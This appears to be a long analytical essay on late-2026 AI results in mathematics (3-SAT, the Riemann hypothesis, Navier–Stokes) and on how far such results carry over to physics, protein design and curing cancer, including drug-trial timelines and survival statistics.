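The other announcement refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had relied on for 25 years. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Each condition involves three variables, and the task is to tell whether some choice of values meets them all. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. Cleverer methods had reduced the base from 2 to about 1.3, and the hypothesis was that no method could get below some fixed base above 1. OpenAI's models found an algorithm that, for large enough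 n, beats every such base, and supplied a Lean proof. Anthropic posted its own refutation and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Researchers published simpler proofs within days.

This does not settle P versus NP. For 3-SAT, that question is whether some algorithm always finishes within n steps raised to a fixed power, such as n³. There is a lot of room between such an algorithm and an exponential one. An algorithm that took 2^√n steps, for instance, would refute the hypothesis and still be useless on large puzzles:

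| Variables | n³ steps | 2^√n steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁶ | about 10³ | about 10³⁰ |
| 10,000 | 10¹² | about 10³⁰ | about 10³⁰¹⁰ |
| 1,000,000 | 10¹⁸ | about 10³⁰¹ | about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ |

If P equals NP, the Exponential Time Hypothesis must be false, but the reverse doesn't follow. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. To prove it, they would need to show that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve 3-SAT, and finding a faster algorithm can't show that. The refutation weakens one informal reason for the belief, which was that researchers had found nothing better than exponential time for 3-SAT in decades of trying. It also removes the support for many results that other problems are hard, because those results assumed the hypothesis.

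### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people announce proofs of the hypothesis every year and almost all are wrong. Alpöge's proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper.

The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof for a simpler, related problem. Stepanov wanted an upper limit on the number of solutions an equation has in a finite number system. He constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution, in the way that (x − 2)⁵ is zero five times at 2. A polynomial has no more zeros than its degree, even counting repeats, so there cannot be many solutions. This method is hard to carry over to the whole numbers because repeated zeros are normally detected by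 differentiating, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

Alpöge had two ideas for getting around this in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude towards the right version of the full problem. Claude then did most of the technical work, some of it in areas where Alpöge is not an expert. It suggested, among other things, imitating repeated zeros with a very long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is a standard way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another, and the chain would contain about √X of them for a sum over the numbers up to X. Alpöge dates the earliest step to 6 October and seems to have finished on 15 November, so the work was under way when Ismail spoke.

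Alpöge's role is the main difference between this proof and OpenAI's October results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes Quanta Magazine's comparison of those mostly single-prompt results with Alpöge's months of expert guidance. The proof doesn't show whether a model could have done this alone in November, since nobody has reported what Claude would have done without that guidance.

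The checking took about a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof on four grounds:

- The statement is the one already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
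- Several proof checkers accepted the export, including con-leche and another that comes with a formal proof of its own reliability.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. An independently written kernel checked all 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on and found no errors. The theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. They cover both the original Riemann Hypothesis and the generalized version for a family of related functions.

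Understanding the proof will take longer. A version in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, cut the Lean code from 17 million lines to about 76,000, and the shorter version had also passed every check by the next day. The proof shrank more than 200-fold in five days, so the original evidently contained a great deal of padding. Rubinstein has also been writing a guide for human readers with the help of AI models. At 265 pages it was still incomplete in late November, and it reduced the hypothesis to 13 assumptions that it did not prove.

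On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Masullo says it is far from ready.

### How much of mathematics this is

TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems for the October release and published results on 372, or 9 percent. OpenAI considers 63 percent of those fully solved and another 27 percent solved in special cases. That makes about 234 complete solutions, or 6 percent of the problems the model tried. OpenAI had earlier reported a success rate of 45 percent, so the rate evidently depends heavily on the problems chosen.

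Six percent is an extraordinary figure for problems that specialists had left open, and it probably understates what the model could do. Each result took only about three hours of computing, and a longer effort may still solve some of the remaining problems. The zeta function shows how quickly this can happen. In early October a model proved that a quarter of the strip contains no zeros, and by late November Alpöge and Claude had proved that all the zeros in the strip lie on its centre line.

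Leech and colleagues count 90 AI successes on a list of the 500 most important open problems, a rate of 18 percent, which is twice the overall rate. AI models drew up the list, so its ranking deserves some caution. Only 21 percent of the 372 results are counterexamples, where one lucky find can settle a problem. The rest are mostly general proofs.

Until November, a sceptic could say that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. Yudkowsky argues that the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it as the test before seeing what AI could do. That is a good answer for this one problem, but it doesn't show how many of the other 3,600 or so problems AI could solve with the same effort.

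We can't easily say what those failures have in common, because OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, all of them successes. In November, Quanta Magazine singled out one weak spot, the search for curves of high rank. These are equations whose solutions in fractions need many independent starting points to generate, and finding a record-breaking example is a different task from proving a general theorem. Another weak spot is the six-state busy beaver machines. Neither people nor AI had solved hundreds of them, including Antihydra.

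Four of the seven Clay prize problems remained open in December 2026:

- **P versus NP**, for the reasons above.
- **The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture**, which would read off how many independent solutions in fractions certain cubic equations have from a function related to zeta.
- **The Hodge conjecture**, about which features of a geometric space come from shapes that polynomial equations can define.
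- **Yang–Mills existence and mass gap**, which asks for a rigorous foundation for a type of theory in particle physics and a proof that its lightest particle has positive mass. OpenAI's third discovery of 26 October concerns a closely related theory, but Pagel's count of solved prize problems does not include it.

Even stating such problems formally can take a lot of work. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib in November, according to Xena. Until experts have checked those lines, mathematicians could not be sure that a proof of the Lean statement proved the conjecture itself.

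### How soon people expected this

Before any of these results, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, guessed that AI would be much better than people at mathematics in about ten years. He reasoned that mathematics is a closed system, so a program can set itself problems and test its own proofs. If "soon" means about ten years and "solve" means outdoing mathematicians at proof, Ismail's claim about mathematics was fairly ordinary by October.

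Forecasts about particular problems were far too cautious. Williams reports that Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Clay problem by the end of the year. According to Yudkowsky, a week before the Riemann hypothesis was settled, forecasters still didn't expect that to happen until 2035.

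These mistaken forecasts are a reason to distrust confident claims that a given problem is decades away. They are a weaker reason to believe that all other problems will be solved soon, because people remember the forecasts that a breakthrough proved wrong and forget the ones about problems that stayed open. In September a reader of Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, quoted a recent post there as not expecting a solution to P versus NP anytime soon, and asked why not, given the result on fluid flow. Nobody has a good way to measure how far away such a proof is, so neither the post's forecast nor the reader's doubt had much evidence behind it.

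## Whether solved mathematics unlocks physics and biology

The most natural argument for Ismail's second claim, that solving mathematics will open the way to breakthroughs in physics and biology, goes like this:

1. Scientists express their theories in mathematics.
2. Their open problems are waiting for mathematics that nobody can do yet.
3. So an AI that solved all of mathematics would release those problems.

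The first premise is true of physics and partly true of biology, where much of what people know is a list of parts and their functions. The second is more doubtful. The physicist Paul Dirac made a strong case for something like it in 1929, when he wrote that physicists already knew the laws underlying all of chemistry and that the only difficulty was solving the equations. Living things consist of chemicals, so perhaps progress in biology depends on the same calculations.

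Even if all of mathematics were solved, calculating what a cell will do would require knowing which molecules it contains and where they are, and equations can't provide that information. Solving a mathematical problem can also mean proving that no shortcut exists. Computer scientists have shown that finding a protein's most stable fold is NP-hard even in a drastically simplified model, so if P and NP differ, no algorithm can do it quickly for every protein in the model. Proving that they differ would settle a famous question in computer science, but it would not give biologists the structure of any protein.

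### What holds a problem up

Two puzzles about planets show why the second premise needs care. In the 1840s Uranus was drifting from its predicted orbit. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated that planet's position, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of it. Mercury was drifting too, and in 1859 Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, but there wasn't one. Newton's theory of gravity was slightly wrong, and Einstein explained the drift in 1915 with general relativity. Le Verrier's mathematics was sound in both cases, but he couldn't have learned from it whether the cause was an unseen planet or an error in Newton's theory.

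So at least three things can hold up a scientific problem:

- **A missing calculation or proof.** Scientists have the right equations but can't work out what follows from them.
- **Missing data.** Galaxies rotate as if they contained a great deal of invisible matter, for example, and physicists have many consistent theories of what it might be. They need a detector to find out which is right.
- **The wrong theory or variables.** Scientists don't know which equations apply, or which quantities belong in them.

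Some problems in physics clearly need a proof. In 2014 the physicist Giorgio Parisi, who later won a Nobel Prize, and four colleagues were studying jamming, in which particles such as grains of sand lock together into a rigid mass. Two numbers in their theory added up to 1 whenever they computed them, and for a decade they couldn't explain why. Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam* reports that Parisi and a colleague solved the problem with help from Claude. They needed 40 prompts and had to correct some errors, according to Live Science's *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI*, but the core idea in Claude's first attempt was right.

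Mathematics can also help when the existing theory is wrong. Einstein wrote general relativity using a geometry of curved spaces that Riemann had developed 60 years earlier, for reasons that had little to do with Mercury's orbit. An AI that had worked out every kind of geometry would give physicists more candidate theories, but they would still need observations to choose among them.

### The equations of fluid flow

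The fluid-flow result that OpenAI announced in September 2026 is a good test of how much a theorem does for science, because engineers use these equations every day. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to each small parcel of a fluid. When the density is constant, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f and ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity, p the pressure divided by the density, ν the viscosity, and f any outside force per unit of mass. The left side of the first equation is the parcel's acceleration. The right side combines the push from pressure differences, the effect of viscosity, which evens out the parcel's velocity with that of its neighbours, and the outside force. The second equation expresses the assumption that the fluid is incompressible.

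Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a blow-up. Charles Fefferman's official statement of the prize problem, written in 2000, lists four alternatives, and a proof of any one settles it. Under A and B, smooth solutions always exist when there is no outside force, either in unlimited space (A) or in a space that repeats at regular intervals (B). Under C and D, solutions can break down in those same two settings, with a smooth outside force allowed.

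OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced proofs of statements C and D, with a formal version in Lean. A group with about 10,000 agents working at once found the solution 88 hours after the effort began. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that one OpenAI researcher put the computing cost at several million dollars. The article also credits much of the groundwork to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

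The flow in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* starts from rest and forms a vortex. Fluid spirals in towards the axis and escapes along it, and the core gets thinner and faster. Let τ be the time left before the blow-up, and h a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. Apart from constants:

- The core's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2).
- Its height shrinks slightly more slowly, like τ^(1/2 − h).
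- Its speed grows like τ^(−1/2 − h).

The core's volume is therefore about τ^(3/2 − h), and the square of its speed is about τ^(−1 − 2h). Its kinetic energy is about the product of the two, τ^(1/2 − 3h), which falls to zero as τ does. The speed can become infinite while the energy stays finite because so little fluid is moving that fast.

The hard part was keeping the force smooth. It is easy to write down a flow that blows up and then use the equation to work out what force would produce it, but that force usually becomes infinite too, which the prize rules forbid. The agents surrounded the core with rings of oscillating flow. These rings draw energy from the differences in speed around the core, and they carry momentum in a pattern that cancels the infinite part of the force, leaving a smooth one.

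This blow-up could not happen in a glass of water, because the equations treat a fluid as continuous at every scale and water consists of molecules. As a rough estimate, again leaving out constants, the core's speed multiplied by its radius stays near the viscosity. In water, that gives a speed of about a kilometre per second at a radius of one nanometre. The core is then only a few molecules across and its speed is close to that of sound in water, so the fluid is no longer even approximately continuous or incompressible, and the equations stop describing it before the blow-up occurs.

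The outside force is unrealistic too. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026) proved that a blow-up of this type cannot happen if the force vanishes or is analytic near the point where the speed becomes infinite. A force is analytic if its values in one small region determine it throughout. "The most important problem is unsolved," the mathematician Luis Silvestre said in Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*. Córdoba correctly replied there that every fluid we know of is under some outside force. But the usual example is gravity, which is practically uniform over a small region, and the theorem rules out this type of blow-up under a uniform force. A different type of vortex might still blow up without an outside force. In November, *Local Reynolds number criteria for the regularity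 of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) still listed the versions without a force as open. OpenAI's agents found a blow-up without any outside force for fluids without viscosity, but ordinary liquids and gases all have some.

Justin Beroz, who runs a company specialising in turbulence, was asked in Kovac's *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* what the result changes for engineers, and answered "not much". Engineers already treat the equations as an approximation and use them where they work. But Beroz does describe a bottleneck in developing new airplanes, which can take a decade and 30 billion dollars. About half of that goes on physical prototypes and wind-tunnel tests, because the simulation software isn't good enough. Better software would need better mathematics, in the form of faster ways to approximate a turbulent flow.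 The second premise may well be true of that problem, but the prize was for a different one, and a model that can find blow-ups may or may not be good at finding faster approximations.

### Black holes and quantum gravity

When physicists already have the equations, AI can save them months of work. The Moon raises tides on Earth, but by a standard measure a black hole does not deform at all when another body pulls on it. In June 2025 the physicist Alex Lupsasca published hidden symmetries of the relevant equation that explain why. Two months later he gave the problem to a new ChatGPT model, which did the calculation in under 30 minutes, as he told the Harvard Gazette (2026). OpenAI reports that it took about 18 minutes, with minimal guidance. The model rediscovered a known result, but physicists have since used AI to get new ones. In *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), the physicist Matthew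 Schwartz describes supervising Claude through a particle-physics calculation that took two weeks instead of the usual year. The work went through more than 110 drafts, and he found that an expert still had to check it.

*Solving an open problem in theoretical physics using AI-assisted discovery* (Woodruff, 2026) reports a system built around Google's Gemini that derived exact formulas for the gravitational waves that cosmic strings would emit. Cosmic strings are extremely thin, dense threads that some theories predict the early universe left behind. The system searched through many possible derivations and tested them numerically as it went. Nobody has ever detected a cosmic string. Astronomers can use the formulas to recognise the waves, but they need observations to find out whether the waves exist.

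A November result concerns the Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and every force except gravity. Experiments have confirmed it in great detail, yet physicists lack a complete mathematical definition of it. One way to define such a theory is to replace space and time with a grid of points, but the Standard Model treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, which is very hard to reproduce on a grid. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that the physicist Nathaniel Craig supplied a strategy for doing so, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did most of the detailed proof. Craig calls the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". It is still unclear, among other things, whether the grid version approaches the real theory as the grid gets finer.

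Quantum gravity is a different sort of problem because physicists don't know what theory combines general relativity, which describes gravity, with quantum mechanics, which describes matter. On 25 November Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, posted *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (2026), an 83-page proposal that he developed with GPT-6 Astra. It describes empty space in terms of intersecting cones of light. Chandrasekaran reports that it reproduces Einstein's equations in the appropriate limit, along with Stephen Hawking and Jacob Bekenstein's formula for the entropy of a black hole.

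The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim responded the next day in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (Oppenheim, 2026), writing that the paper does not come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. The paper starts from the classical theory and converts its quantities into quantum ones, an approach that stalled in the 1980s. The order of multiplication matters in quantum theory but not in classical theory, so a single classical theory can lead to several incompatible quantum theories. None of these is guaranteed to reproduce general relativity at large scales. Oppenheim finds that the paper avoids a few of the old problems and assumes away or omits the others. He has a rival theory in which gravity isn't quantum, but these difficulties are well known and don't depend on it.

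If he is wrong and every step in the paper is correct, physicists would have a consistent theory but still wouldn't know whether it was true. Matching the entropy formula is weaker evidence than it sounds, because string theory and loop quantum gravity, the two best-known rivals, have produced versions of the same formula. Nobody has measured a black hole's entropy. A black hole as heavy as the Sun should glow at less than a ten-millionth of a degree above absolute zero, and the much warmer radiation left over from the Big Bang would mask that glow. Even if an AI produced many consistent theories of quantum gravity, physicists would have no experiment to choose between them.

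### Protein design and an unexplained enzyme

Scientists know the laws that govern atoms but can seldom calculate from them what a large biological molecule will do. In November OpenAI published a study of how well its general-purpose models could design proteins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the models worked by reasoning and writing ordinary code. For one target, the model first proposed how two proteins might fit together, then wrote a program to explore shapes that would support the fit.

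The main laboratory test checked whether small proteins would bind to a chosen target, as many drugs do. A partner company, Onava, made 322 designs for five targets, and 35 of them (10.9 percent) bound. Every target had at least one success, but 18 of the 35 bound to a single protein involved in inflammation, and another target had only one success, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

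GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes, but specialised biology models supplied the sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, and picked the candidates to test. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares the 10.9 percent with the 19 percent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different targets. In a second experiment, OpenAI's models rewrote the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 70 percent of the 182 new versions bound. Redesigning part of a working protein is evidently much easier than designing a new one from scratch.

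Claude has done better when it could run specialised programs itself. The testing company Adaptyv Bio found that 354 of Claude's 1,320 designs (26.8 percent) bound, with successes on 14 of 15 targets. The programs' ability comes more from data than from theorems. NVIDIA, for example, trained one on over a million protein structures, some measured in the laboratory and others predicted by AI from such measurements.

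Calculation could in principle settle whether two molecules bind, since binding depends on known physics and the designer knows what both molecules are made of. With a perfect calculation, OpenAI would have known in advance which 35 designs would work. In practice, Onava had to make all 322 in the laboratory to find out. A designer also needs to know whether a protein sticks to anything else in the body, whether it stays intact, and whether binding has any useful effect. Those answers depend on the rest of the body, much of which biologists haven't measured.

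Mathematics played even less of a part in a discovery that Anthropic announced in September. Biologists first noticed CRISPR as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA. It turned out to be a defence against viruses, and biologists made it into a tool for editing genes. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about 950 Claude agents search a huge DNA database for similar oddities. The agents analysed more than 200,000 sequences and found an unknown enzyme system, now called ART, in viruses that infect bacteria, according to *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* (Kanchwala). One agent spotted the telltale repeats by eye, according to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026).

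Researchers confirmed the finding in the laboratory, but they don't know what the system does, so it is too early to call it a gene-editing mechanism. Hunt reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that the finding had become controversial by early October. The history of CRISPR suggests how much work may remain. Biologists reported the first CRISPR repeats in 1987, showed in 2007 that the repeats were part of a defence against viruses, and made the gene-editing tool in 2012. No missing theorem delayed them during those 25 years. AI agents might have noticed the pattern and guessed its purpose sooner, but somebody would still have had to infect bacteria with viruses to test the guess.

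### Adam Frank's objection

Three days before Ismail spoke, the astrophysicist Adam Frank published a reply to people making almost the same claim. *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (Frank, 2026) argues that success in mathematics means little for talk of "solving physics" or curing cancer. Mathematics, like chess, has formal rules, which machines were always going to be good at applying. The other sciences study a messy physical world and advance through experiments whose results AI can't foresee. Most of what scientists try to explain, such as mountains, life and societies, doesn't follow from axioms, and people know about it only because they live among it.

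The comparison with chess understates what the models did. The rules of proof are fixed, but they give no indication that one should surround a shrinking vortex with pulses. Frank's point about experiments is stronger. Parisi's problem needed only a proof, while ART, cosmic strings and quantum gravity all need evidence that no proof can supply. But human scientists can't foresee the results of a new experiment either, and they have still made progress.

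That suggests the best reply to Frank is to drop the second premise and argue that the general reasoning that produced the theorems will help biologists, even if the theorems themselves don't help much. The protein study is some evidence for this. OpenAI's models are general-purpose, and らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026) quotes the company's announcement, which describes their written work as apparently drawing on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology together. An unreleased OpenAI model matched or beat specialised programs on many of the design tasks, mostly in computer tests. The study also found the models weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence. Specialised programs do this well after training on measured structures, and reasoning evidently doesn't yet make up for that training.

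If this reply is right, it no longer matters whether AI solves all of mathematics. A model could be excellent at biology without settling the Hodge conjecture, and settling it would not guarantee that the model was any good at biology.

The second part of the reply is that AI can design experiments and increasingly run them. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a research group, formed in the spring of 2026, that has its own laboratory for testing what Claude proposes. AI could speed up biology a great deal this way, because a good experimenter can learn more from each test and skip many that aren't worth doing. But a proof checker such as Lean can reject thousands of failed attempts in the time a biologist needs to grow one batch of cells. Human cells in a dish divide about once a day at best, and running many dishes at once doesn't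 make them divide faster.

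## What curing cancer would take

Cancer kills more than 188,000 people every week, according to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*. Doctors have also been curing many patients for decades, so a prediction that AI will bring "a cure" must mean something more. Ismail's third claim can't be tested until someone defines what would count as a cure.

### Remission, survival and cure

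In a partial remission the tumours have shrunk, and in a complete remission scans and blood tests no longer detect any cancer, though many cancer cells may remain. A tumour one centimetre across holds roughly 100 million to a billion cells, and scans miss many smaller tumours.

Five-year survival is the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis, usually adjusted for deaths from other causes. It includes people who still have cancer, and earlier diagnosis can raise it without helping anyone. Suppose a man learns at 67 that he has lung cancer and dies at 70. If a scan had found the same cancer when he was 64 and he had still died at 70, he would count as a five-year survivor.

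A cure means that the cancer is gone and will never come back. Nobody can confirm this for a living patient, but statisticians can confirm it for a group if, after treatment, the patients' death rate falls to that of similar people who never had the cancer. This takes longer for some cancers than for others, because testicular cancer usually returns within two years if at all, while some breast cancers return after 20.

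Some treatments give patients most of the benefit of a cure without curing them. People with chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, can now expect to live almost as long as anyone else if they take a daily pill such as imatinib. Most have to keep taking it. Even among patients who stop after years of deep remission, about half relapse.

The American Cancer Society's statistics for 2026 put five-year survival in the United States at 70 percent for all cancers together, up from about half in the mid-1970s. The average hides enormous differences:

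| Cancer | Five-year survival |
|---|---|
| Thyroid | 98% |
| Prostate | 98% |
| Testicular | 95% |
| Melanoma (skin) | 95% |
| Lung | 28% |
| Liver | 22% |
| Pancreatic | 13% |

The figure for prostate cancer partly reflects screening, which finds many slow-growing tumours that would never have killed anyone. For most solid tumours, survival depends heavily on whether the cancer has spread. Surgeons can often cure a patient by removing a tumour that is still in one place. Once a cancer has spread to distant organs, only about a third of patients live five years. But chemotherapy cures most men with testicular cancer even after it has spread, and about nine in ten children with the most common childhood leukaemia survive.

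"Curing cancer" could reasonably mean having treatments that cure most patients with each common type, including patients whose cancer has spread. A cure for one more type would be wonderful but a lesser achievement, and researchers have found such cures several times without AI.

### Many diseases that keep changing

A cell becomes cancerous when changes in its DNA let it multiply without the usual restraints. Many different changes can do this, in many kinds of cell, so "cancer" covers more than 200 diseases with different causes and mechanisms, according to a post by the public-health researcher Catherine Young quoted in *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype* (Huffington, 2026). Jane Healy, a cancer-research executive at Merck, told Drug Discovery and Development that even two people with melanoma have tumours with different mutations. A drug aimed at one person's mutation may do nothing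 for the other.

Each tumour also evolves. Its cells make copying errors as they divide, and occasionally an error protects a cell from a drug. If one cell in 10 million is resistant, a tumour of a billion cells contains about 100 resistant cells before treatment starts. The drug kills the rest and the patient goes into remission, but the 100 survivors need about 23 doublings to become a billion again. If they double once a month, the cancer is back in about two years and the drug no longer works.

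One answer to drug resistance is to give two drugs at once. If one cell in 10 million resists each drug, and the two kinds of resistance arise independently, only one cell in 100 trillion resists both, so a tumour of a billion cells will almost certainly contain none. Doctors learned to cure childhood leukaemia with combinations of drugs. The method often fails in other cancers because resistance to one drug is not independent of resistance to the other. A single change can protect a cell from both drugs, for example by helping it pump out foreign molecules, and some cells survive by going dormant instead of mutating. Side effects also add up, which limits how many drugs a patient can take.

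AI could help choose combinations of treatments, but it would need data on what is in the tumour. A biopsy samples only some of the cells, and Transformer notes that measuring a cell's contents kills it, so researchers can't watch the same cell become resistant. Programs that predict protein structures, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, learned from a huge public archive of measurements, but no comparable archive exists for how cancers develop inside people.

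### From target to approval

A new cancer drug usually goes through seven steps:

1. **Target.** Biologists look for something, usually a protein, that the tumour needs and healthy tissue can do without.
2. **Molecule.** Chemists find or design a substance that acts on the target, reaches the tumour and lasts long enough in the body to work.
3. **Animal tests.** Researchers look for benefits and harms in cells and animals, and the company works out how to manufacture the drug.
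4. **Phase 1.** A few dozen patients take the drug, mainly to establish its safety and the right dose.
5. **Phase 2.** Up to a few hundred patients take it, and doctors look for the first signs of an effect.
6. **Phase 3.** Hundreds or thousands of patients receive either the new treatment or the existing one, at random, so that doctors can compare the results.
7. **Approval.** A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviews the evidence.

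The first three steps take 4 to 7 years, and human testing and approval take another 10.5 on average, according to Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI*. Other estimates of the human stages are lower. OpenAI gives an average of nearly 7.5 years for clinical trials. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group, studied drug programmes between 2011 and 2020 and broke the figures down by stage:

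| Stage | Average time, all drugs | Cancer drugs that succeed | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 49% | Choosing doses |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 25% | Choosing patients, finding early signs of benefit |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 48% | Recruitment and paperwork, but not the follow-up |
| Approval | 1.3 years | 92% | Preparing and reviewing documents |

Multiplied together, these rates mean that about 5 percent of cancer drugs entering phase 1 reach the market, compared with about 8 percent of all drugs. A company needs around 19 cancer drugs in trials to get one approval.

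AI can speed up the steps before phase 1 the most. Albert Bourla, Pfizer's chief executive, has said that it is cutting drug discovery from years to months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. But even if discovery took no time, an average drug would still need a decade of testing. More candidates don't automatically produce more medicines either. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* reports that the number of candidates roughly doubled in the past decade while approvals stayed at about 50 a year. Formation Bio acquires drug candidates and takes them through clinical trials, so it has a reason to stress the later stages. But the trend began before modern AI and fits what others in the industry say.

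The quality of the candidates matters more. Three-quarters of cancer drugs fail in phase 2, often because the drug's target matters less in people than in mice. If AI doubled the success rate in that phase and changed nothing else, twice as many cancer drugs would reach patients. That would require a better understanding of the disease, because designing a molecule that binds more tightly to the wrong target wouldn't help.

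### If the ideal molecule existed today

Suppose that in December 2026 a chemist already had a perfect drug for pancreatic cancer that has spread. Nobody would know that it was perfect, so it would have to go through testing like any other. The ordinary dates below use the average durations for each phase and allow 18 months for animal tests and manufacturing. The fast dates assume that everything goes well and that doctors combine the first two phases:

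| Step completed | Ordinary pace | Fast pace |
|---|---|---|
| Animal tests and manufacturing | Mid-2028 | Autumn 2027 |
| Phase 1 | Late 2030 | Autumn 2028 |
| Phase 2 | Spring 2034 | Combined with phase 1 |
| Phase 3, measuring survival | Autumn 2037 | Autumn 2030 |
| Approval | Around the end of 2038 | Early 2031 |

The fast pace is ambitious but has precedents. Doctors first gave imatinib to patients in June 1998, and the FDA approved it in May 2001, before any phase 3 trial had finished. The agency accepted the disappearance of leukaemia cells from the blood and bone marrow as a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for longer life. If it approved the imaginary pancreatic drug on a similar measure, such as tumour shrinkage, approval could come in 2029, saving about two more years. Speeding up the agency's review could save a year at most.

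A surrogate can also mislead. In 2008 the FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth. Later trials found that patients taking it didn't live longer, and the agency withdrew that approval in 2011.

The size of a drug's effect matters too. Trial designers compare treatments by the hazard ratio, which is the death rate with the new treatment divided by the death rate with the old one. If half the patients get each treatment, the number of deaths needed for a 90 percent chance of detecting a real difference is roughly

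42 ÷ (ln *HR*)²,

where *HR* is the hazard ratio and ln is the natural logarithm. For a trial that enrols 1,000 patients at once, this gives:

| Fall in death rate | Deaths needed | Wait if half of patients on the old treatment die in a year | Wait if 2% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 510 | 14 months | 40 years |
| 50% | 90 | 2 months | 6 years |
| 90% | 8 | 1 week | 9 months |

Real trials would enrol more patients instead of waiting 40 years, and nobody would approve a drug based on eight deaths. The formula is unreliable for such small numbers, and a week is too short to find most side effects. Still, a trial could show a benefit much faster for a spectacularly effective drug than for an average one, especially against a cancer that kills quickly. Proving a cure would take longer, because doctors would have to wait to see whether the cancer came back. If phase 3 finished enrolling patients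 in autumn 2029, five-year results would arrive in 2034 even on the fast schedule.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

No drug that companies label as AI-discovered had reached the market by August 2026, according to Transformer. The most advanced clear example, Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, treats a disease that scars the lungs, not cancer. Insilico used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule. In a phase 2a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained some lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on the placebo lost a little. Dubach (2026), in *AI can now design drugs in seconds*, considers Insilico's drugs the furthest along in the field.

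How far AI-designed cancer drugs have advanced depends on what counts as AI. Relay Therapeutics used computer simulations of how a protein moves, along with machine learning and ordinary laboratory work, to design a breast-cancer drug that entered a phase 3 trial in 2025. Iambic, which describes its approach as AI-led, began human trials in 2024 of a drug that targets another breast-cancer protein. It raised 150 million dollars when it went public in October 2026 (Wu, *Iambic, an AI drug discovery specialist, banks $150M in an IPO*, 2026). Isomorphic Labs, which Google created to build on AlphaFold, raised 5 billion dollars in November but had not yet started a human trial, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Pfizer Touts Gradual AI Integration* (2026).

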